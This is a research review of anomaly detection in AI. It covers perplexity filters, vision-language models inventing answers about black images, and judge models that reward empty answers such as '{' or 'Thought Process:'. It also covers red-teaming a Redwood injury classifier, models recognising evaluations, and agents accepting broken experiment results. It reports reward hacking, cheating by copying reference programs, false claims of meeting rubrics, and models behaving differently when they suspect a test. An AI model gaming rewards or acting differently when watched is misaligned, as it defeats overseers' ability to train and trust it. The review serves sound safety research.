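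Averaging can hide a short burst of gibberish in a long text. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and another 10 tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 20. Some filters therefore calculate perplexity separately for short stretches of text, called windows.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions of the filter on prompts containing gibberish that a search program had added to change a model's response. Both caught every such prompt, but the filter also flagged about one in ten prompts from a standard set of ordinary instructions. If 10 prompts in 1,000 contained such gibberish, a filter with these rates would catch all 10 and raise about 99 false alarms.

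According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a single perplexity threshold may not suit every topic, because computer code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The paper predicts that the check will work only against prompts that people can't interpret. A fluent text can have low perplexity even when it is completely wrong for its context. For example, the tomato sauce recipe that one small model wrote in reply to a coded request would probably pass the check.

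Perplexity also combines several kinds of oddness that people distinguish. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared ordinary sentences with ungrammatical and otherwise strange ones. The probabilities did not reliably separate the ungrammatical sentences from the rest, which they should have done if they isolated grammar.

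Models have similar trouble with meaning. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared sentences about improbable events with sentences about impossible ones. Models more often failed to give the possible sentence the higher probability when the word that made the other sentence impossible was closely related to its context. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), model probabilities matched people's ratings of how likely events were quite well overall, but they varied widely among events that people rated as having almost no chance of happening, and they didn't separate impossible events from inconceivable ones. Perplexity therefore detects strings that look like noise reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether readable text makes sense.

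### Answering questions about a blank image

The checks so far look for oddness in general. Another approach is to test whether a model's activations distinguish one obvious anomaly from normal inputs. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, did this with nine vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They replaced the photographs for 1,000 questions with completely black images.

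Hong and Quan then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell black images from the original photographs. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind of image) was at least 0.99 at each model's best layer. In eight of the nine models, it was at least 0.996 from the first layer onwards. When they assigned the labels at random in three of the models, the probe's accuracy never exceeded 0.53, so it wasn't just finding patterns in arbitrary groups.

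Despite this, the models invented answers to the black images at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. Hong and Quan also tried random noise and unrelated photographs that contained none of the objects in the question. The table shows how often five of the models gave answers that the image couldn't support, in percent:

| Model | Black image | Random noise | Unrelated photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14.3 |
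| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 67.9 | 15.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 |

The invented details can be convincing. Given a completely black image and asked where some pieces of fruit had probably come from, Pixtral-12B said a grocery store and cited a grocery bag in the image.

Some answers counted as inventions are more defensible. In another published example, a model said that a black image contained no skis, which is true. Since 350 of the 1,000 questions were about whether an object was present, the highest rates probably overstate how much the models invented. Hong and Quan also acknowledge that general knowledge is enough to answer some of the questions. These problems can't explain the difference between 1.1% and 99.4%, because every model answered the same questions.

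To find out where the process failed, Hong and Quan measured two effects of removing the photograph. The first was how much more probable it made statements such as "The image is completely black". The second was how much it changed the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. They sorted the 9,000 combinations of model and question as follows:

- In 5.6%, the statements about a missing image became little or no more probable.
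- In 18.6%, they became more probable, but the probabilities for the answer hardly changed.
- In 28.1%, both effects were large, but the model still invented an answer.
- In 47.8%, both effects were large, and the model declined to answer or said that the image was blank.

Hong and Quan call the 28.1% "visual sycophancy", although no user was pressing the model for an answer. They reported 75.9% in earlier versions of the study because they had wrongly counted many explicit refusals as inventions. The corrected figure still depends on where they set the thresholds, and varies from 14.7% to 35.8% as the second one moves.

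Two people who didn't know the categories read a sample of the replies. Of the 25 visual-sycophancy replies on which they agreed, 20 were direct answers with no sign that the image was blank, which anyone who opened it would have seen immediately.

The two newer Qwen3-VL models invented answers to 4.7% and 1.1% of the questions about black images, compared with 45.8% and 40.4% for the two Qwen2.5-VL models. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the later stages of training caused the improvement, but they couldn't separate these from other changes between the generations. Greater size didn't help Llama-3.2-Vision, whose rate rose from 45.8% in the 11-billion-parameter version to 76.4% in the 90-billion-parameter version. When Hong and Quan tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real photographs over its answers to blank ones, its rate of invented answers to black images rose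 to 99.7%.

### Representing an anomaly and acting on it

A model can fail on an odd input in two ways. It may not represent the anomaly, so its activations are the same as for a normal input, or it may represent the anomaly but not act on it. The network that had never learned to tell dogs from cats largely failed to represent the difference. The models that invented answers about black images did represent the blankness, since a probe could read it, but they answered anyway. The small model that kept redrafting its reply after describing a string as unreadable also failed to act on the anomaly.

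The same distinction applies to ordinary mistakes. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. If a model answers that a red traffic light is green, the information that the light is red may be missing from its activations, or present but unused. The researchers used a probe to look for the correct answer in the activations for the relevant part of the image. They estimate that the information was present but unused in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of another's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

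Veikherman and colleagues gave the probe information that the models lacked: where the object was and which answers to compare. "Present" therefore means that the information could be extracted with that help. There is some evidence that the models could have used it too. Increasing their attention to the relevant object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found the information as where it hadn't.

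Information that a probe can read may still play no part in producing an answer. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined three models' errors on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the correct answer was the top choice at some middle layer. Zhang then replaced activations in those layers with activations from another question that the model had answered correctly. If the final answers depended on those layers, this should have corrected some of the errors, but it corrected none of 50 in one model, none of 44 in another and at most one of 50 in the third.

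Zhang concludes that the readable signal didn't cause the answer, but both parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. When the correct answer was "no" and the model said "yes", a middle layer favoured "no" less than 5% of the time. The middle layers may have favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed. That would match the correct answer whenever the model wrongly said "no", even if the layers used no information from the image. The replacement activations also came from questions with the opposite correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, that opposite is the wrong answer the model had already given, so there was little reason to expect the replacement to correct it.

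Hong and Quan make a more limited claim about their blank images. Their probe shows that the activations differ when the photograph is missing, but not that the models use this difference when they answer.

An anomaly that a model represents but doesn't act on is easier to monitor for than one it doesn't represent, because a separate program could read the signal in the activations. If a layer doesn't represent the anomaly, neither a program nor a person inspecting its activations can find it there. But Hong and Quan's probe was so accurate partly because they had already chosen the anomaly and given the probe labelled examples of it. The general checks don't need such examples, but they miss many inputs that a person would find obviously wrong.

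## What happens when a model that accepts nonsense grades other models?

When a judge model accepts nonsense, the model it grades can learn to produce nonsense instead of answering the question. A person would notice in seconds, but training programs pass the grades along automatically, so nobody has to read the outputs. Whether the model learns a particular meaningless string depends mainly on how often it already writes that string and how often the judge accepts it.

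### How a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A simple program can grade the responses when every answer is a number, but developers often use a judge model when a correct answer can take many forms. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the response, then answers YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a variant in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is that rating rescaled to between 0 and 1.

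Large developers use such judges too. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored responses against reference answers in one stage of training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria, meaning lists of points to grade, in training or data preparation.

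The training program receives only the reward, so it reinforces a bracket that the grader accepts just as it would a correct solution. The model then writes brackets more often and collects more rewards for them, which reinforces them further. A person reading the responses would stop this early, but even a small experiment can involve 76,800 graded responses.

In the collapsed run that first alerted Zhao and colleagues to the problem, Qwen2.5-7B trained on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct, and the training program used no other measure of performance.

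### How often judges accept an empty answer

The researchers then gave 12 judges ten empty answers to questions from five collections. Four of the answers were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were three English opening phrases and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, each with nothing after it. A judge's false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct, and here every answer was wrong.

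The table gives each judge's average rate over all ten answers and five collections, and its highest rate for any one answer on any one collection. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average false-acceptance rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
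| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not tested |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not tested |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a colon as an answer 24% of the time and a blank space about 36% of the time. General-Verifier, a model built for grading, rejected most of the empty answers but accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school mathematics. A judge can therefore have a low average acceptance rate but still accept one particular empty answer most of the time, and a model in training needs to find only one such answer to be rewarded without solving the problems.

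Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. An organisation that compared its judge with people only on ordinary answers would have missed this problem, because ordinary answers are hardly ever blank. Developers who test a language model only on typical logs before using it to audit AI agents would likewise miss failures on unusual ones.

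Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their solution with the reference answer, ignoring the response. When the researchers left the question out of the judge's instructions, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting nonsense fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. That fits the explanation, but the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-ended questions, so something else must contribute. Asking judges to reason before their verdict, and taking the majority of five verdicts, helped some judges but made others much worse. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

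Retraining was more dependable. The researchers started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 new ones, all labelled wrong. Each new answer was only the first sentence of a longer solution, such as a stated plan to find the median. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to produce a judge called Master-RM-7B. It almost never accepted any of the ten empty answers used to test it, even though none of them had appeared in the added examples. Its grades also matched people's grades as well as GPT-4o's did.

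Most of that improvement came from training on the original 160,000 answers. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and learned from those answers alone, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The new examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test covered only empty answers, so it doesn't show how the retrained judge would treat a wrong answer accompanied by a claim that it is right.

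### Which weakness a model exploits

A high false-acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that a model will exploit the judge. Huang and colleagues compared a small judge with a version retrained to grade more accurately. After about 450 steps of training against the retrained judge, the model's rewards rose sharply. But the model was getting worse by the grading of GPT-4o, which independently checked its answers to 1,000 sampled questions at each checkpoint. In this run, the model produced the lone "{" and also submitted long stretches of gibberish. The original judge was less accurate and accepted empty symbols nearly as often in tests (24% of the time, compared with 30% for the retrained judge), but no model exploited it in their runs.

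Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a string only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. A string's exposure is the number of rewards it can expect to earn in one training step:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses in which the untrained model writes the string, and a is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a string that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time receives 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 rewards. A string written 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time receives 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3. Training should therefore favor the first string, even though the judge rejects it much more often.

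Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used seven judges and 14 patterns of worthless answer, including lone symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and messages posing as system notices. Of the 36 main training runs, 24 paired four of the judges with hard and easy problems, nine tested whether the findings held for the other three judges, and three were controls. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct, but its results did not affect training.

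Only 19 of the small model's 174,760 initial responses matched any of the 14 patterns of worthless answers, which is too few for training to build on, so the researchers planted the patterns. Before each main run except the controls, they briefly trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They rotated these percentages so that every pattern was planted at each level.

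A pattern counted as exploited once the share of all test outputs that were wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns and in none of the controls. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the false-acceptance rate multiplied by how often the model wrote the pattern. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the one the model wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it was highest on neither measure.

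The formula also explains the puzzle from Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against both judges. The retrained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%, so exposure was much higher with the retrained judge. On hard problems, the model exploited the retrained judge in all three runs and the original in one. The retrained judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers.

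Planted answers made up about a quarter of the preparatory examples in the main runs, far more than one would expect in practice. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their prediction before training. One pair was close to the worked example above. The model began a false claim of authority 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The model wrote an empty "explanation" 0.6% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 90%. The claim of authority won by step 60. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure won.

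Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. Even after one pattern fills most of the outputs, the model can switch to another that the judge accepts more often, provided it still writes that other pattern occasionally. This happened in three of the four runs where the first winner had the lower false-acceptance rate. Removing one known weakness may not help much. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that had won before, and the model exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

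The experiment shows that exposure can predict exploitation in a small model with planted weaknesses. It can't show how often exploitation arises without planting, because no exploitation occurred in the three control runs. The runs that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues describe are better evidence on that point, because nobody planted weaknesses and the trained models were larger, though they still had only 7 billion parameters.

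### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, but Lyu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026. Although it was instructed to reject nonsensical answers, it accepted "{" on 84.7% of 471 problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2% and a fake system notice on 0.6%. It accepted essentially nothing else. The garbled prompts that models act on usually contain some readable words, but a judge can't recover an answer from a lone "{".

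Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and no other string. So newer judges can be far more resistant, but one of them had an isolated weakness that would have looked minor in an average over 14 patterns. Testing a judge on a list of strings can also miss a weakness to strings that aren't on the list.

The rates also depend heavily on the instructions and questions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" at most about 24% of the time on any collection. With the instructions and questions used by Lyu and colleagues, the same judge accepted it 86% of the time. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names a judge that did badly in these tests but doesn't give the instructions it received, so this doesn't establish that the judge rewarded empty answers in Qwen3's training.

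xVerify, a different type of judge, was more reliable. It gives its verdict directly, whereas most judges first write some text, which a misleading answer can influence. xVerify accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it in the runs by Lyu and colleagues. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against a larger version of xVerify, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's independent grades.

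### Why hard problems matter

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model exploited the judge in 12 runs, all of which used hard problems that the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the model exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems. There were no pairs in which it did so only in the run with easy problems.

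The cause is probably the way that training compares responses. The method, called GRPO, samples a group of eight responses to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted response has an advantage of

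√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Suppose the model fails a hard problem seven times and writes "{" once, and the judge accepts only the bracket. Then q is 1/8 and the bracket's advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem, the judge might accept the bracket along with four correct solutions, so q is 5/8 and the advantage is about 0.7. The same mistake by the judge has more than three times the effect on the hard problem. In the actual runs, the ratio was about 2.6.

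Training encourages the bracket when the judge accepts it and discourages it when the judge rejects it, so training reinforces the pattern overall only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's average response. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A string that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time therefore does much better than average on hard problems and slightly worse than average on easy ones, so a model has little to gain from the bracket on problems it can already solve.

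The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But *Kevin* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different kind of task, training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A smaller model often cheated by copying the reference program. *Kevin* attributes this to the same calculation: when every honest attempt fails, a cheating attempt may be the only one that earns a reward. Switching to a more capable model reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

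### Random errors do less harm

Judges can make many mistakes without ruining the model being trained, if the mistakes don't favour any particular kind of answer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the grades. In one test, each time a problem came up, they inverted all the results for its group of responses with a fixed probability. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score with clean grades, though given the uncertainty the loss could be nearly 3 points.

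If a fraction e of groups is inverted, the average push from training is (1 − 2e) times its normal size. When e is 20%, the push is 60% as strong and still points in the right direction. A judge that always accepts "{" is different because its mistakes all push the same way. Its error rate could be close to zero at the start of training, when the model almost never writes "{", and very high at the end. Plesner and colleagues point out that their random errors don't represent such persistent blind spots.

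### What reading a few outputs can catch

Exploitation makes a string common, and people can find common things with a small sample. If a share s of outputs contains an obvious error, a random sample of n outputs includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 5% of outputs contain the string (s = 5%), someone who reads 60 random outputs (n = 60) has a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five per cent is also the smallest increase that Lyu and colleagues counted as exploitation. After the collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe, reading one output would almost certainly have been enough.

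| Share of outputs with the error | Chance that 60 outputs include one | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Reading only the outputs that the judge accepted can improve a reviewer's chance of finding the string. In the example where the model writes the string 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, accepted copies make up 1.2% of all outputs. If the judge accepts 20% of outputs overall, as on the hard problems, those copies make up 6% of the accepted outputs, and a sample of 60 accepted outputs has about a 98% chance of including at least one. The reviewer also learns immediately that the judge is at fault.

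A person has one advantage over a second judge model because two models can miss the same errors. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to expose the problem, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepts some empty answers too. When the person checks also matters. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60 of a roughly two-hour run, so a person who looked only at the end could discard the model but not prevent the damage.

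The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises the error on sight. Sampling fails for rare errors, as the last row of the table shows, for errors confined to a type of task that the sample leaves out, and for errors that look plausible. If a problem affects 5% of outputs but the reviewer notices only one in ten of the errors, the chance of catching it in 60 outputs drops from 95% to 26%, the same as for a 0.5% problem that the reviewer always recognises.

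Training does produce plausible errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly stated that its responses met the grading criteria, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. A reviewer would have to compare the response with the request to notice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges scored a trained model above the original when they followed a rubric, but preferred the original when they compared overall quality without one. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual slips. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, so a person checking individual grades against it would have found nothing wrong.

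Some changes in a model's output look odd only across many responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality had favoured responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. A single goblin in a metaphor is harmless, so a reviewer would have had no reason to flag it. But after the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. An employee who had noticed a few mentions asked for the words to be included in a check of verbal habits, and the increase became clear only when OpenAI counted them.

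## What have red teams and case studies found when people judged the same inputs?

People have recognised many errors that a model accepted. But they disagreed with one another more often about inputs written to get past the model, and they sometimes saw that something was wrong without knowing what. The evidence comes from story passages that a classifier passed as harmless, staged tests that models could often distinguish from real use, and experimental results and photographs in which people noticed something odd.

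Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. It can prove that a failure exists but can't show how common it is, because the searchers don't sample at random. Someone also has to decide whether each find is a failure, so the results depend on that person's judgement as well as on the model's behaviour.

### Injuries that a classifier passed

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to build a classifier that would reject every sentence in which a character was injured. A language model wrote the sentences, each continuing a fan-fiction story. The researchers chose injuries partly because people without special training could recognise them.

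Contractors read three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, then answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". "Yes" meant that, on the most natural reading, the new sentence introduced an injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries. Most training passages had one labeller, but each test passage had two, and a third person settled any disagreement.

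The two labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of the passages that people had written to get past the classifier. These writers had evidently moved towards borderline cases, where people were less sure too. In one passage, a narrator claims to be fine and a friend says to look at the injured hand. In the continuation, the friend replies in exasperation that it is the narrator's only one. The researchers read this as mentioning the loss of a hand, but another reader might decide that the narrator had lost the other hand long before and that the sentence adds no new injury.

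Contractors first wrote such passages by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. GPT-3 then paraphrased their passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new passages included.

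They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the search time both with and without the tool. An earlier abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reported that the time without the tool had tripled. The revised figure is 2.2 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

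Ordinary testing did not show how easily people could find failures. Among 100,033 passages not written to fool the classifier, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. They also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, which mattered little because the language model could write another sentence. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.8, far above Anna and Ben's 2 in the earlier example. Yet a contractor with the tool could get an injury past the original classifier in 13 minutes.

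Redwood Research later said that its first account of the project had been too positive. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The retrained classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The injury in that passage is obvious, whereas most of the contractors' examples were borderline. The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury ambiguous.

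The longer search times may also overstate the improvement. Redwood suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs that a passage was made with the tool. That would slow the contractors down without making the classifier better at recognising injuries in other passages. Retraining did not reduce its failures on randomly chosen passages. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence about today's models. The researchers expected larger models to make fewer such mistakes but still to misunderstand some things that people understand.

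More recent work on judge models had a similar result: when Lyu and colleagues blocked one weakness, the model in training soon exploited another.

AI models now also do some of the red-teaming. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, an "auditor" model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the results of any software that the tested model calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for concerning behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several versions of the conversation, and picked the version with the most concerning behaviour. For all three models in this comparison, that version was more concerning than a single 30-turn audit, but much less realistic than audits that used a similar amount of computing to improve realism.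 A red team's findings therefore depend on what its members, human or AI, are told to look for and how their results are selected.

### Telling a test from real use

Realism matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It might hide a tendency it would show in real use, or do something drastic because it assumes nothing is at stake.

The most direct comparison between people and models is in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from the MATS research training programme from early 2025. Its three authors rated how realistic 198 prompts and transcripts looked, then asked models to do the same in 162 different ways. The ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each correlated with the authors' average at about 0.6 for chats and about 0.8 for agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with software. A correlation of 1 would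 mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

The two models agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of about 0.9) than with the authors. The models may have relied on cues that people gave less weight, but the authors often disagreed among themselves, and averaging three inconsistent ratings would lower any model's correlation with them. The study also treated the authors' opinion as the correct answer, so it measured whether models and people found the same things realistic and could not show which were better at identifying real use.

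The project led to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), which used the actual origin of each transcript as the correct answer. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), summarises its results for nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. A reader's comment on the interim report quotes the paper's description of this ability as "substantial, though not yet superhuman", which suggests that people were still better at the task.

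Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, and 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. If the ratings follow bell curves, the formula for choosing between two clips applies here too, and these scores correspond to a d′ between about 1.0 and 1.7. Models therefore do this fairly well when asked, but they still make many mistakes. The scores don't measure how often a model would think of the question unprompted, and they can't be compared directly with the results from 2025 because the transcripts and questions were different.

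When models judge whether a situation is staged, they respond partly to things that have little to do with that question. In a separate experiment, six models rated how much transcripts resembled real use. All the transcripts came from real use, and one of the six models had written the replies in each. Every judge rated the transcripts with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

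### Why a scenario can convince its author but not the model

People who write scenarios usually check whether they make sense. For *SchemeArena* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing whether agents scheme, a language model rated 200 scenarios and people rated 40. Both judged whether the task was feasible with the tools provided and whether the situation fitted real-world practice. A scenario can pass both checks and still contain signs of a test that its writer never considered. In the 2025 interim report, multiple-choice options and placeholder file names made models more likely to suspect a test, while typing errors and changes of plan made a transcript seem more real.

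A model can also find a task practical and still conclude that it belongs to a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks based on realistic programming and office work. The model classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. An author who asks only whether a task resembles real work would miss that the model can still identify it as a test.

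A model might suspect that it is being tested even if the test perfectly imitates real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks for which nobody yet uses these models. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test. If nine in ten requests of a certain kind are staged and look identical to the real one, a well-informed model should put the chance of a test at 90% every time, even when the request is real. The test would still be informative in that case, because the model would be equally suspicious in real use.

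Current tests are far from perfect imitations. Ahlqvist and colleagues paired transcripts of Petri audits with real transcripts and asked the tested model which of each pair was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time. They also tried a refined version of the audit, in which the auditor drafts each move several times and a copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and selects the most realistic.

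| Tested model | Standard audit chosen as more realistic | Refined audit chosen as more realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In standard audits, harmful requests tended to be open, and Sonnet 4.6 refused them. In the refined audits, a plausible user placed the harm inside routine work, and the model went along with it more often, sometimes after its own reasoning had identified the problem. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour in the refined audits. Much of its concerning behaviour in standard audits consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing, and the refined audits rarely created the conditions for that. These results don't isolate the effect of suspicion, because making the scenarios more realistic also changed the events in them.

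Comparing transcripts in pairs can also distort the results. Menon (2026), in *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, compared ten staged transcripts with ten real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the staged transcript as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. When the same models rated each transcript separately, no staged transcript scored higher on average than any real one. In pairs, however, Sonnet 4.5 chose the staged transcript 28% to 45% of the time, even after Menon balanced the order. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate how realistic the audits would seem if the model saw each one alone.

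*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes tests more realistic by taking a real session with an AI agent and staging only what happens next. A judge model then compares both the original session and the continuation with other real sessions. If the judge picks the continuation as real less often than it picks the original, the staging has probably made the test recognisable. A third of the comparison sessions contain misconduct, so that bad behaviour alone isn't a sign that a transcript is a test.

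### Results that research agents accepted

An AI agent that runs experiments has to judge whether its results make sense. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents act as scientist, programmer and auditor, and people write none of the code. In one robotics experiment, the trained control program never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts. Every attempt was logged as a normal completion, and the system did not detect the problem.

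In another case, videos showed objects floating, robots missing their targets and grippers closing on empty air. The agents treated the videos as normal evidence, while people could see immediately that something was wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that the robots had failed. However, the Agon system itself wrote an appendix that seems to describe the same videos. According to the appendix, the robots had worked correctly, but the software that produced the videos had frozen and corrupted the images. The researchers spent a day believing that the experiment had failed.

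If the appendix is right, the people noticed a real anomaly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The agents were right that the run was valid, but only because they hadn't questioned a faulty video. Settling the matter required the simulator's record of where the robot and the objects had been, not a closer look at the video. The team responded by requiring the system to send videos to a person at regular intervals.

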